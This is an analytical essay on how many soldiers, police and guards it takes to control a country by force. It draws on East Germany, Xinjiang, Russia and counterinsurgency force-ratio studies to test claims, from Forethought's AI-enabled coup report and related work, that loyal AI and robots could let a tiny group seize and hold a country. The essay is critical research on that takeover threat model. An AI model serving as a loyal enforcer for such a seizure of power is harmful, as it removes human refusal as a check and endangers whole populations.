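# How many people it takes to control a country by force, and how far machines reduce the number

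## Deciding what to count

A state that controls people by force relies on soldiers, police, paramilitaries and guards to patrol streets, stand at checkpoints, make arrests and run prisons. Together they make up the *security force*, whichever ministry pays them. *Support staff* assist them by supplying, repairing, analysing and administering, but do not themselves fight, patrol or guard. The usual way to compare security forces is by *force density*, the number of security force members per 1,000 inhabitants of the area they have to control.

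Machines now do part of this work. Cameras and software provide surveillance, drones fly over borders and battlefields, and *ground robots* (uncrewed land vehicles, or UGVs in military sources) carry supplies and sometimes weapons. Some writers think machines could eventually reduce the number of people needed to almost zero.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the boldest version of the claim in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. They argue that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace human soldiers, so that a very small group, or a single person, could seize a country and keep it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process in which governments automate their police, intelligence services and armies bit by bit and come to depend less on the people who now staff them. Both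 works are about the future, and Forethought states that its scenarios require AI far beyond today's, including AI that can run robots able to do everything a soldier or a manual labourer does. The record of present-day drones cannot refute claims about such machines, but it can show which parts of the work machines already do and how many people the other parts still take.

Headcount matters because people who carry out orders can also refuse them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains a government. If it does too much harm to its own police and soldiers, or to the part of the population it recruits them from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Whole units or single officers can also refuse a particular order. Forethought likewise treats human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a check that has mattered throughout history. The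 strength of this check is uncertain, since many security forces have obeyed orders to fire on crowds, and a large force doesn't guarantee restraint. Headcount is closer to a count of the opportunities for refusal. A ruler who needs fewer people faces fewer of these opportunities, and can choose and reward the remaining people more carefully.

### Four meanings of headcount

"How many people does it take?" has at least four answers, and arguments about automation often slide from one to another:

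- People exposed to danger, meaning those whom a bullet, a bomb or an angry crowd can reach.
- People on the payroll, meaning everyone who draws a wage for the work, on shift or off, support staff included.
- People whose cooperation is indispensable, meaning the fewest who must keep working for control to continue.
- People who give the orders.

A robot could replace the two guards on duty day and night at a gate, with one operator steering it from a control room some kilometres away. The number of people in danger at the gate would fall from two to none. The payroll would fall from about ten to about five (the arithmetic is below), plus whoever charges and repairs the robot. The number of people giving orders would not change. How far the robot "replaced the guards" therefore depends on which of these groups is counted.

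The number of people on the payroll can also differ from the number who are indispensable. *Security Staff Assessment and Relief Factor Recalculation* (2024), a study of Virginia's state prisons by the consultancy CGL Companies, reports that over a decade the prison department filled on average only 84 percent of its security jobs. The prisons stayed open, but the study found housing units without supervision and captains doing the work of ordinary officers, and it judged some prisons dangerously short of staff. The indispensable number was evidently lower than the number of jobs in the budget, though nobody could say exactly what it was, and the prisons got worse well before they reached it.

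The number of people a force needs also differs from the number who can stop it by leaving. Suppose a force of 8,000 could keep control with 5,000. Then 3,000 people could quit without ending its control. But if only a dozen of the 8,000 know how to keep the radio network running, those dozen could end it in a week by quitting. The smallest possible staff is 5,000, but the power to refuse depends partly on the dozen specialists. Automation may well create more such specialists even as it cuts the total.

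A dictatorship ordinarily has one person at the top giving orders to a very large security force. A country in which the number of *indispensable* people came close to one would be new.

### Seizing and holding, steering and autonomy

Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions (usually several hundred soldiers each) where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200. We can learn little from these cases about how many staff it takes to hold a country, because the plotters inherit police stations, prisons and ministries that others built, and rely on most of the people inside to turn up for work the next morning. Holding a country means keeping these institutions running every day, possibly for years, against opponents who have had time to organise. An estimate of the smallest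 staff therefore has to cover everyone needed to hold the country. The claim at issue also covers holding power, because Forethought expects that a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI systems after the coup.

Denial is also different from control. One of Forethought's invented scenarios ends with thousands of small drones patrolling a capital and putting down opposition. Armed drones over a square can achieve *denial*, which means making an area too dangerous for others to enter or use, as a minefield does. *Control* is more demanding because it requires the ability to find, stop, search, detain and give orders to the people who live in an area.

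The terms for machines are also easy to confuse. An *uncrewed* machine has nobody on board, but people may still control it from elsewhere. An *autonomous* machine can carry out a task, or part of one, without a person steering it. A drone may hold its course autonomously but depend entirely on a person to choose what it looks at. *One-to-many control*, in which one operator runs several machines at once, falls between individual remote control and full autonomy. Forethought describes the military AI systems in use at the time of writing as designed to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for whether an action is legal, but its own scenarios assume full autonomy. The distinction makes a large difference to the count because a remotely controlled machine still needs an operator, who has to be paid and can refuse orders.

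### Six groups of tasks

No single figure for "automation of the security force" would mean much, because the work is so mixed. It helps to divide it into six groups:

- Watching: observing streets, borders and communications, and working out what the observations mean.
- Patrol and armed response: moving through an area, and arriving with weapons when something happens.
- Guarding, checkpoints and searches: holding a fixed place, deciding who may pass, and going through vehicles, houses and clothing.
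- Arrest and investigation: taking a particular person into custody, and establishing who did what.
- Detention: keeping prisoners locked up, fed and alive.
- Supply, repair and administration: everything that keeps the other five going, most of it the work of support staff.

The boundaries between the groups are rough. A police officer may patrol, search a car and make an arrest in one shift, so dividing a published headcount among the groups takes some judgement. The division is still useful because the groups differ in how much physical contact they require with people who may resist, and machines will probably do better where less contact is needed.

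The figure to look for in each group is the *reduction factor*, the number of people a task took before automation divided by the number it takes afterwards. If 100 people once did a job and 20 do it now, the factor is five. The 20 must include the operators of the new machines, or the factor will be too high. The factor applies only to the task measured. If 200 people in a force of 1,000 are watchers, and cameras cut their number tenfold to 20, the force still needs 820 people, so the reduction factor for the whole force is about 1.2.

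### Why one post takes five people

A guard post that never closes must have someone on it for 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. The *staffing factor* is the number of people an employer needs to keep one such post filled day and night, and it comes from a single division:

staffing factor = hours the post must be filled in a year ÷ hours one employee is available in a year

*Civil Service Employees*, part of a US Army training text on guard forces, calculates how many hours a civilian guard works in a peacetime year. Forty hours a week for 52 weeks makes 2,080 hours. Twenty days of leave, ten public holidays and thirteen days of sickness take away 344, leaving 1,736, or about 1,750. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, so it requires about five guards. To find the hours of duty a post requires, *Computation Of Security Force Requirements*, from the same text,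 multiplies the number of people on the post by the hours it operates each day and the number of days it operates. A two-person patrol that runs twelve hours a day therefore takes as much labour as a one-person post that never closes. In the Army's worked example, from *Manpower Requirements*, a site with 91,120 hours of duty a year, equal to a little over ten permanent posts, needs 53 civilian employees.

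Ordinary working time is similar. *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table of OECD figures from the Japanese labour institute JILPT, gives 2016 averages of 1,822 hours for American workers and 1,714 for Japanese workers. This is only a loose check, because the figures include part-timers and JILPT cautions that their levels are not suitable for comparing countries.

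Prison systems offer a better one, since they calculate the factor from their own leave and training records. ASCA (2014), an association of prison administrators, calculated a factor of 5.10 for Nevada's prisons, compared with the 4.80 the state had been assuming.

| Workforce | People per permanent post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on guard duty, US planning figure | 4.7 | calculated from *Civil Service Employees* |
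| Civilian guards, US planning figure | 5.0 | calculated from *Civil Service Employees* |
| Nevada prisons, 2014 | 5.1 | ASCA |
| Virginia prisons, 1997 | 5.1 | CGL Companies |
| Virginia prisons, 2024 | 6.3 | CGL Companies |
| Twelve other US prisons, prison systems and jails, 2019–2024 | 5.3 to 7.6 | CGL Companies |

An officer in Virginia had 2,087 paid hours a year, of which leave took about 376 and training about 271, leaving about 1,440 before breaks. Much of the training time belonged to recruits, who are on the payroll for months before they can fill a post. CGL Companies calculated that the department needed 1,353 more people (about 7,904 instead of 6,551) to fill the same posts. High turnover therefore leaves a force with fewer people who can fill posts than it has on the payroll, which could matter a good deal for a regime whose guards keep leaving.

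All these figures are American, and five is near the low end of the recent ones. Using it probably understates the necessary staff somewhat, which favours the claim that few people would suffice. In an emergency, however, fewer people can cover a post. Two people who each work twelve hours every day, or 4,380 hours a year, can keep it open. A garrison might do this for weeks, but a permanent workforce probably could not do it for years. Longer shifts alone do not reduce the staff needed. CGL Companies found that eight-hour and twelve-hour rosters need the same total staff, because people on twelve-hour shifts work fewer days.

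The factor of five applies only to posts that must be filled at all times. In Virginia, an eight-hour weekday post took 1.5 people, including cover for absences, and an office that can close when its clerk is ill takes one. The number of investigators or mechanics needed depends on workload, which is measured in cases or repairs. An operator's post in a control room takes five people if it must be filled day and night, as the gate did. For large military drones, the counterpart to the staffing factor is the *combat line*, the aircraft and people needed to keep one drone over an area around the clock.

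### The steps of the estimate

1. Count the security forces that states use now and those that past occupiers used, and turn both into force densities. Multiplied by a country's population, these give a starting headcount.
2. Divide that headcount among the six groups of tasks.
3. For each of the first five groups, find out what machines have actually replaced, and work out a reduction factor that includes their operators. Where machines achieve denial but not control, the factor for control stays at one.
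4. Divide each group by its own factor and add up what remains. Dividing the whole force by the best factor in any one group gives a wildly low answer.
5. Where no headcount exists, count permanent posts and multiply by five. A headcount from the first step must not go through this multiplication, because it already includes the people who are asleep or on leave.
6. Work out supply, repair and administration last, since every machine in the other groups adds to them.
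7. Ask how many of the people in the total are indispensable, and what would happen if they refused.

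## Counting the people who police and repress today

Ordinary police forces give a lower end for the starting headcount. A 2006 United Nations analysis found a median of roughly 3 police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. The UN relies on what governments choose to report, and the series in Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people* (2023) stops in 2015. Kyiv Post's *Russia's Interior Ministry Warns of 40% Staff Shortages as Police Lose Officers* gives more recent figures of about 2.6 per 1,000 for the United States, 3.4 for the European Union, 1.3 for India and 1.2 for China.

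Even in a peaceful country, the number of police depends on who is counted. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) gives 2.3 sworn officers per 1,000 Americans, or 3.1 police employees per 1,000 if the civilian staff of police departments are included.

The choice of whom to count matters more for states that repress on a large scale, so each case below has two counts. The narrow count covers full-time regular police and the paramilitary troops a state keeps for internal use. The broad count adds secret police, informers, auxiliaries and hired guards, as far as their numbers are known. Neither count includes the ordinary army.

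### East Germany

East Germany had about 16 million people when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Its regular police force had 73,000 members, and its barracked police and interior ministry troops numbered another 22,500, according to figures Zenz (2018) cited in testimony to a US House committee. The narrow count is therefore 95,500, or 6.0 per 1,000 people, twice the UN median.

The secret police, the Stasi, was almost as big as all of these forces together. It had 91,015 full-time employees by 1988, according to BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after 1990. Including them raises the density to 11.7 per 1,000 people. The Stasi also had about 189,000 informers, 173,000 of them in counter-intelligence, according to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that historians had earlier put the number of informers at 174,000. With the 189,000 informers, the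 total is about 375,500 people, or 23.5 per 1,000. Including the ruling party's factory militia would raise it further.

Informers did not work full time, though. If each one gave the Stasi two hours a week (an invented figure), the 189,000 informers would have done the work of about 9,500 full-time employees. They would then add only 0.6 per 1,000 to the available labour, but almost 12 per 1,000 to the number of people whose cooperation the state was using.

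### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, had about 23.6 million inhabitants in 2015, nearly half of them Uyghurs. In the year after Chen Quanguo became its Communist Party secretary in August 2016, the region advertised 100,680 security jobs, thirteen times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. Xinjiang publishes no police headcount, so *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) uses the job advertisements instead.

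In a draft of their paper, included in Zenz's testimony, Zenz and Leibold started from an estimated 21,480 police in Xinjiang in 2007, assuming that the region then had three quarters of the national average per head. From 2008 to August 2017 the region advertised about 140,000 police jobs. They assumed that it filled 75 percent of these jobs and that 3 percent of the force left each year. This gives 112,886 police in 2017, or 4.8 per 1,000 people.

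The 75 percent is a guess. The density would be between 3 and 3.5 if the region filled only half the jobs, and a little over 6 if it filled all of them. The comparison with the rest of China is also somewhat imprecise. Zenz and Leibold put the national force at 2.625 million and its density at 2.1 per 1,000, but that headcount in a population of about 1.39 billion gives 1.9.

The figure of 4.8 police per 1,000 people is only 17 percent above Hong Kong's in the same year. The makeup of the force was more unusual, because 86 percent of the new jobs were for assistant police, who were hired on short contracts and have no power of arrest. If the region filled three quarters of these jobs too, about 65,000 of the 113,000 police were newly hired assistants. Allowing for a few thousand assistants hired earlier, roughly 45,000 were regular officers, or 1.9 per 1,000 people.

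Most of the assistants went to "convenience police stations", small neighbourhood posts that stood 300 to 500 metres apart in the densest parts of Kashgar and Ürümqi. An analysis for the Jamestown Foundation estimated that there were 7,500 of them, with around twelve assistant jobs advertised for each. With a staffing factor of five, twelve assistants can keep two or three on duty around the clock. The whole network would need some 90,000 assistants to keep about 18,000 on duty.

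These figures leave out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under military command that patrols, staffs checkpoints and puts down unrest. Its strength in Xinjiang is unknown. Zenz and Leibold mention a BBC figure of 70,000 for 2013 and anecdotal accounts of 200,000. Carrdus (2023), in *Policing East Turkistan*, written for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, considers 200,000 feasible. He counts at least seven detachments in the region, which he puts at up to 30,000 troops each. But he also compares these detachments to army regiments, which normally have a few thousand soldiers at most. If 30,000 is the size of a whole provincial contingent, Xinjiang's two contingents would have at most 60,000 troops. The BBC's 70,000 looks safer.

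With 70,000 paramilitaries, the narrow count is about 115,000 people (4.9 per 1,000), and the broad count, which includes the assistants, is about 183,000 (7.7 per 1,000). With 200,000 paramilitaries, the broad count would rise to 13.3 per 1,000. Carrdus points out that the published police estimate also omits the police and militia of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state-owned enterprise that runs its own courts and prisons.

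### Russia

Russia had 6.4 Interior Ministry officers per 1,000 people in 2024, one of the highest ratios in the world, according to Kyiv Post. This figure seems to count authorised posts rather than serving officers. RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Decree Increasing Number Of Police Officers To 938,000 By 2025* puts the authorised strength for 2025 at 938,000, which is also 6.4 per 1,000 in a population of about 146 million.

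Many of those jobs are empty. Interior Minister Vladimir Kolokoltsev reported a shortfall of 212,000 for 2025, when 80,000 officers left and 58,000 joined, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Calls for Ukraine War Veterans to Fill Russia's Police Staffing Shortages* (2026). Subtracting the shortfall from the authorised strength leaves about 726,000 people, or 5.0 per 1,000. The shortage continued in November 2026, when Kolokoltsev asked regional governments to top up police pay, according to The Moscow Times' *Глава МВД заявил о нехватке денег и попросил губернаторов скинуться в бюджет* (2026).

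The National Guard, which handles riots and protects important sites, is harder to count. The Moscow Times' *Putin Expands Rosgvardia's Role* (2026) puts it at around 370,000 personnel as of 2024. The Spectator's *Is Putin paving the way for a crackdown?* (2026) gives about 180,000, but adds that the Guard's own security company employs at least as many again. The larger figure may well include these hired guards. If so, the narrow count for Russia, without these guards, is 906,000, and the broad count is about 1.1 million. Some of the Guard serve in occupied Ukraine, so both counts slightly overstate the force inside Russia.

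### How far the choice moves the answer

| Case | Narrow count (per 1,000) | Broad count (per 1,000) | What the broad count adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN median, 2006 | 3.0 | not available | |
| United States, early 1990s | 2.3 | 3.1 | civilian police staff |
| East Germany, 1988–89 | 95,500 (6.0) | 375,500 (23.5) | Stasi staff and informers |
| Xinjiang, 2017 | 115,000 (4.9) | 183,000 (7.7) | assistant police |
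| Russia, 2025 | 906,000 (6.2) | 1,096,000 (7.5) | the Guard's security company |

The broad count is about 20% higher than the narrow one for Russia, more than 50% higher for Xinjiang, and almost four times as high for East Germany. East Germany's files became public after its state collapsed, whereas nobody outside the Russian and Chinese security services knows how many staff and informers those services have, so these gaps are not good evidence that East Germany relied on helpers far more than the others. Xinjiang and Russia would probably move up the table if their archives opened.

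At the narrow densities of the three repressive cases, a country of ten million would employ about 50,000 to 60,000 people. Adding full-time secret police, assistants and hired guards raises the total to roughly 75,000 to 120,000. The higher range is the better starting point for estimating the payroll, because the people it adds do work that machines would have to take over. Informers should be counted separately, because counting them as full-time staff would exaggerate how much labour automation saves.

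### Few rulers, many enforcers

Around 1930, Britain had roughly 400,000 administrators, soldiers and police in India, or 1.5 per 1,000 people in the provinces it ruled directly, which had a population of some 270 million. At least five in six of the 400,000 were Indian. In round figures, the total included about 60,000 British soldiers, 150,000 Indian soldiers and nearly 200,000 police, almost all of them Indian. British India is a common example of a handful of people ruling a vast population, but that description fits only the Indian Civil Service, which had about a thousand senior administrators.

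These figures are too rough to go in the table, but they are good enough to distinguish the number of rulers from that of enforcers. The density is low partly because it leaves out the village watchmen, headmen and landlords who did much of the daily work of control. The British were few because Indians filled most posts, so a machine that replaced a British district officer would have saved very little labour.

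Xinjiang also recruits locally. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83 percent of the assistant police hired were Uyghurs, though Zenz and Leibold warn that the sample is not representative. They also cite reports that superiors threatened minority officers who wanted to resign with detention in re-education camps. The state evidently still needed these officers, and it had found a way to deter refusal without replacing anyone.

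### How the work divides

Police forces tend to list their staff by department or rank, which doesn't match the six groups of tasks well. Xinjiang's job advertisements are more helpful because they describe duties. The assistants, who made up nearly six in ten of the region's police, mainly patrolled and staffed checkpoints, so they belonged mostly to two groups, patrol and guarding. Monitoring cameras took far fewer people than patrolling. In Ürümqi about 1,000 staff did it, while an estimated 86,000 people, including volunteers, took part in the neighbourhood patrol system.

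East Germany's mix was different. The Stasi employed 49 percent of the country's 186,500 full-time security staff, the regular police 39 percent and the barracked units 12 percent. Much of the Stasi's work was watching and investigating, but about 13,000 of its employees were soldiers, and it had a regiment to protect government and party buildings. Even in a secret police force, a sizeable share of the staff may be guards.

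Quinlivan's American figures give a minimum for support staff. Civilians make up 0.8 of the 3.1 police employees per 1,000 people, about a quarter, and sworn officers do some of the office work too. Putting these fragments together, a plausible split for a force that polices mainly in the street would be:

- half or more in patrol, guarding, checkpoints and searches
- about a quarter in supply, repair and administration
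- the remaining quarter or less in watching, arrest and investigation.

Prison staff would be additional, since in China, for example, they answer to the Ministry of Justice, not the police. The split is rough because it draws on two very different countries, and a force built like East Germany's would have many more watchers. But in a force with the split above, machines that took over all the watching would cut the total by less than a quarter.

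Russia's vacancies suggest that the police jobs hardest to keep filled are those that bring officers face to face with the public. Holod's *В МВД заявили о нехватке силовиков* (2026) reports that the patrol service was short of about 40 percent of its staff, criminal investigation 30 percent, investigative units 27 percent and neighbourhood officers more than a quarter. The interior ministry as a whole was short of about 23 percent, so its other services must have been better staffed on average. Such shortages give a government a strong motive to automate, especially for the tasks machines will probably do worst.

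### When the hidden numbers appear

Official headcounts leave out people the state can call on in a crisis, though they can look adequate in quiet years. When riots broke out in Ürümqi in July 2009, Xinjiang's own forces could not contain them. Beijing flew in nearly 30,000 paramilitary and special police from 31 cities, more than the 21,480 police that Zenz and Leibold estimate the whole region had in 2007. These reinforcements would have raised the number of security personnel per 1,000 residents from about 1 to about 2.4 within days. The Production and Construction Corps also sent its militia, as it had during unrest in the city of Ghulja in 1997.

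Russia has been widening its legal powers to expand its police and National Guard. Shanghaisky's *The Evolution of the Russian National Guard* describes a law of December 2023 that lets the president authorise the Guard to form volunteer units outside its normal structure. The Interior Ministry has drafted an order that would let it give police powers to interns, personnel staff and students at its colleges. Many of the people who could be sent to police the streets under these measures are office staff or students, whom counts of patrol officers leave out.

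A region can bring in security forces from the rest of its country during unrest, so the density of forces there in a calm year is a poor guide to how many people it takes to control the region. A whole country can draw extra people only from its own army or from an ally. The headcount for a country therefore has to include a reserve for periods of unrest, even if those people do other work most of the year.

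## Using past occupations as a benchmark

The security forces counted so far mostly control people who are not in open revolt. To estimate how many are needed when part of the population fights back, military planners study past occupations and counterinsurgencies (campaigns against armed rebels who live among civilians and rely on them for food, money and information). The best-known figure from this work is 20 security force members per 1,000 inhabitants. It has influenced American planning for two decades, although the evidence for it is rather thin.

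### Why planners count inhabitants

An older rule of thumb held that a government needed ten or twelve soldiers for every guerrilla. Richard Clutterbuck, a British veteran of the war in Malaya, called this rule "a dangerous illusion" in 1966, and Quinlivan took up his objection.

Quinlivan writes about stability operations, in which soldiers and police restore and keep enough order for ordinary civil life to go on. They have to protect towns and villages, control the population and cut the rebels off from their supporters. The amount of this work depends mainly on how many people live in the area, since a village needs guards whether twenty guerrillas are hiding nearby or two hundred. Quinlivan concluded that the force keeping order among civilians will almost certainly be larger than the force fighting rebels in the field.

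Another reason not to count rebels is that nobody can do it reliably. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon, compared two databases of past conflicts and found that their figures for insurgent manpower differed by a factor of two in half the cases. Researchers don't even agree on whether insurgents are only the full-time fighters or also include a teenager paid to bury one bomb. A planner can also look up a country's population years before a rebellion starts, when nobody knows how many rebels there will be.

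### Quinlivan's cases

Quinlivan's 1995 article gives the security force and the population for six operations.

| Operation | Security force | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US zone of Germany, after October 1945 | one constable per 450 Germans | | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
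| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | about 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,100 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

The German figure comes from a country that had stopped fighting. Nine American divisions occupied the US zone immediately after the surrender, and the Army switched to a police-type occupation only in October 1945. The new force, the US Constabulary, kept public order and controlled the black market, and Quinlivan judged it entirely adequate for these limited aims. The ratio excludes German police. *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (Goode 2010), written for the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, attributes the low ratio to Germany's complete defeat, after which Germans offered essentially no resistance.

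Cambodia has the same density but is a poor example of control. According to Quinlivan, the UN force by itself had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible ability to coerce or protect anyone. The force also supervised about 60,000 local police, and including them would raise the density to 8.8 per 1,000.

In Punjab, Indian soldiers, paramilitaries and police fought Sikh militants in a campaign that human rights groups condemned for hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Quinlivan points out that even this campaign needed a large force, because the militants had some popular support. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* similarly found that, in campaigns abroad, strategies of coercion needed a higher force density than attempts to win people over. These findings give little reason to think that brutality reduces the number of personnel needed,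 even if it frightens people into obedience.

The ratio for Malaya also depends heavily on who is counted. The 111,100 people were roughly 40,000 regular soldiers, 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables, all full-time. Quinlivan left out a Home Guard of 210,000 because not all of its members were armed or active at any one time. Including the whole Home Guard would raise the ratio to 58 per 1,000, almost three times the usual figure.

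Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". He also warned that the forces he listed did not always achieve anything like victory, and that a large enough force is necessary for success but does not guarantee it. He did not recommend 20 per 1,000 or any other density.

### How 20 per 1,000 became doctrine

The number became politically important in 2003, when Quinlivan applied his analysis to Iraq. At 20 troops per 1,000 people, a population of 25 million would require 500,000 foreign troops. Around the same time, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz publicly rejected the estimate. According to *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), by the Dupuy Institute, a research group that studies past wars statistically, the disorder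 and insurgency after the invasion seemed to prove Quinlivan and Shinseki right.

The 2006 US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24, rejected fixed ratios of soldiers to rebels in favour of force density, the number of counterinsurgents relative to the population. It reported that most recommendations fell between 20 and 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 inhabitants in the area of operations. It said 20 was often considered the minimum, but warned that the number needed depends on the situation. Goode traces the range to Quinlivan's observations of about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya and Northern Ireland, and between 20 and 25 for the international forces in Bosnia and Kosovo.

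Journalists and officials soon treated the figure as an official requirement. When asked what they had meant, the manual's writers told Kneece and colleagues that they had needed some benchmark but considered the research too uncertain for a more explicit endorsement. A minimum of 20 and a range of 20 to 25 both imply that sending fewer than 20 troops is risky, but the range also implies that there is little point in sending more than 25.

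The rule did not last long in official texts. According to the Dupuy Institute, the 2009 joint manual kept the idea of force density but dropped the number, and the 2013 and 2014 revisions contained no force ratios. The 2009 manual also widened the definition, so that planners should count supporting elements and consider their "technological sophistication". An allowance for machines would naturally belong here, but the passage includes no method for making one.

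### Testing the rule

Between 2004 and 2011 several groups of researchers collected much larger samples. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* summarises most of their results, including those of the Institute's own study of 83 conflicts. That study found no link between force density and outcome, but it did find one between outcome and the ratio of government forces to insurgents. Governments that outnumbered the insurgents by more than ten to one nearly always won, and those with two soldiers or fewer per insurgent usually lost. This result depends on the counts of insurgents that Kneece and colleagues distrust.

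Justine Blaho and Lisa Kaiser, at the Center for Army Analysis, tested 34 possible predictors of the outcomes of 74 conflicts. Force density was not a significant predictor, so they left it out of their model.

Goode, at the same centre, instead used year-by-year data on 42 insurgencies to estimate the force that governments had needed to halt and reverse a given level of insurgent violence. His minimum was only 2.8 per 1,000. Governments needed more people as violence rose and fewer where a larger share of the force came from the country itself.

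In 2006 the Army historian John McGrath, like Quinlivan, worked from a handful of operations. Kneece and colleagues put his recommendation in the low teens per 1,000 residents. McGrath also calculated from the police forces of several large American cities that 4.1 per 1,000 residents should do police work. His study was not a statistical test, but the police figure is useful because it separates policing from fighting.

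Kneece and colleagues found the clearest support for a link between density and outcome. They took 41 counterinsurgency campaigns since the Second World War and divided each force by the population of the area where the fighting took place. They then used logistic regression, a standard technique for fitting a curve to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −0.766 + 0.047 × force density

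The probability is 50 percent when z is zero, at a density of 0.766 ÷ 0.047, or about 16 per 1,000. It rises to 54 percent at the manual's minimum of 20 and to 75 percent at about 40, where z is about 1.1. The raw counts show a similar pattern. Governments lost ten of the 16 campaigns below 20 per 1,000. Above 20, the study reports four losses in one count, but its figures imply seven in another, so the contrast may be less sharp than it first looks.

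Kneece and colleagues say that this result is fragile. The link is statistically significant only when they use the population of the fighting area, count every campaign that the government did not lose militarily as a success, and score as indecisive five conflicts that many other researchers score as defeats.

Jeffrey Friedman published the largest test in 2011. He started with an existing list of 173 insurgencies, dropped two, and added data on forces and local populations from 400 other sources. More troops per inhabitant went with only slightly better odds of success. Raising the density from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 inhabitants increased the probability of success by less than 15 percent, and the odds did not jump at 20 per 1,000.

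| Study | Campaigns | Method | Result for force density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dupuy Institute | 83 | compared density with outcome | no link |
| Blaho and Kaiser | 74 | tested 34 possible predictors | not significant |
| Goode | 42 | estimated the force needed to reverse violence | at least 2.8 per 1,000, more as violence rises |
| Kneece and colleagues | 41 | logistic regression, using the population of the fighting area | even odds at 16, 75 percent at 40 |
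| Friedman | 171 | several statistical tests, using the population of the fighting area | small effect, no threshold |

### Why the results disagree

Governments send more soldiers to the wars that are going badly, so a dense force may improve the odds in every war even though dense forces do hardly better than thin ones in the data as a whole. Friedman's small effect is therefore weak evidence that numbers don't matter. Timing is also a problem, because many studies use the largest force a government ever deployed, and Goode notes that forces often keep growing for a while after they have largely beaten the rebels.

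Researchers also disagree about who won. Kneece and colleagues compared how five organisations had scored 36 conflicts, each covered by at least four of the five. The organisations agreed completely on only 11 conflicts. One organisation dissented on another 12, and they were more divided on the remaining 13.

In Algeria, for example, the forces under French command peaked at nearly 60 per 1,000 inhabitants and largely defeated the insurgents, but France then conceded independence. Kneece and colleagues count this as a success because the army was not beaten, and they treat Portugal's wars in Angola and Mozambique the same way. That may be sensible for the Pentagon, which wanted to know how many soldiers prevent a military defeat. But Algeria is a failure if the question is how many people it takes to hold a country, even though France had about three times the recommended density of forces.

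National averages cause a third problem, because insurgencies usually affect only part of a country. In Kenya in the 1950s, the force was 10 per 1,000 inhabitants across the whole colony, but 48 per 1,000 in the area where it was fighting. In Oman, the national figure was 15, but the figure in the rebellious province of Dhofar was 270. For Malaya, Kneece and colleagues excluded the Malay majority, among whom the insurgents had almost no influence, and the density rose from 19 to 38. *Counterinsurgency Force Ratios*, a US military monograph, treats Algeria and Kenya as anomalies that expose gaps in Quinlivan's and McGrath's work, but Kenya, at least, looks less odd when measured by its local density.

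A government can concentrate its force like this only while the rest of the country stays quiet. Suppose that two million people in one region of a country of ten million rebel. Stationing 40 people per 1,000 residents there takes 80,000 people, or 8 per 1,000 nationally. If the other eight million rebel too, the same local density takes 400,000. A low national figure from a regional war therefore cannot show that a small force could hold a country where most people oppose the government.

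These studies also provide little evidence about very small forces. The equation in Kneece and colleagues' study gives a 32 percent chance of success even at a density of zero. A government could not put down a rebellion without any people, so this figure only reflects extending the curve beyond the data. The low end of the curve therefore cannot support the claim that a few hundred people could hold a country.

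### A country of ten million

For ten million inhabitants, the densities translate into very different forces:

- 22,000 people at the density of occupied Germany
- 57,000 at that of Punjab
- 160,000 for even odds on Kneece and colleagues' curve
- 200,000 at 20 per 1,000
- 400,000 for a 75 percent chance on the same curve.

Kneece and colleagues also fitted a straight line to 30 operations that the government side did not lose. It gives about 22 people per 1,000 residents plus a fixed 48,000, or roughly 270,000 for this country. They warn that estimates from their different methods vary by a factor of two or more.

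Scaled to a country this size, the repressive states in the previous section would have 75,000 to 120,000 full-time staff, several times the German figure and about half of what the 20 per 1,000 rule requires. The number needed depends mostly on how many people resist, and how violently. It also depends on whether the force is local or foreign. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that campaigns abroad need a higher density than campaigns at home, and in Kneece and colleagues' data the government side did worse where its force included many troops from developed countries. A government with local recruits and no insurgency can probably manage with far fewer than 200,000. But the tiny group in Forethought's scenarios would have few supporters to recruit from, so in that respect it might resemble a foreign occupier more than an ordinary dictatorship.

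For a foreign occupier, these numbers are only the people in the country at one time. Others have to be resting, retraining or preparing to go. If a fixed share of the force is always deployed, the time each soldier spends at home follows from the length of a tour:

time at home = length of tour × (1 ÷ share deployed − 1)

If soldiers serve six-month tours and a fifth of the force is deployed at a time, they get 24 months at home between tours. If a third is deployed, they get 12, which Quinlivan thought would leave too little time to train for other wars and would drive experienced soldiers to resign. Keeping 200,000 foreign troops in the country therefore requires a total force of 600,000 with a third deployed, or a million with a fifth deployed. Even the 22,000 troops in the German case require a total of 66,000 or 110,000.

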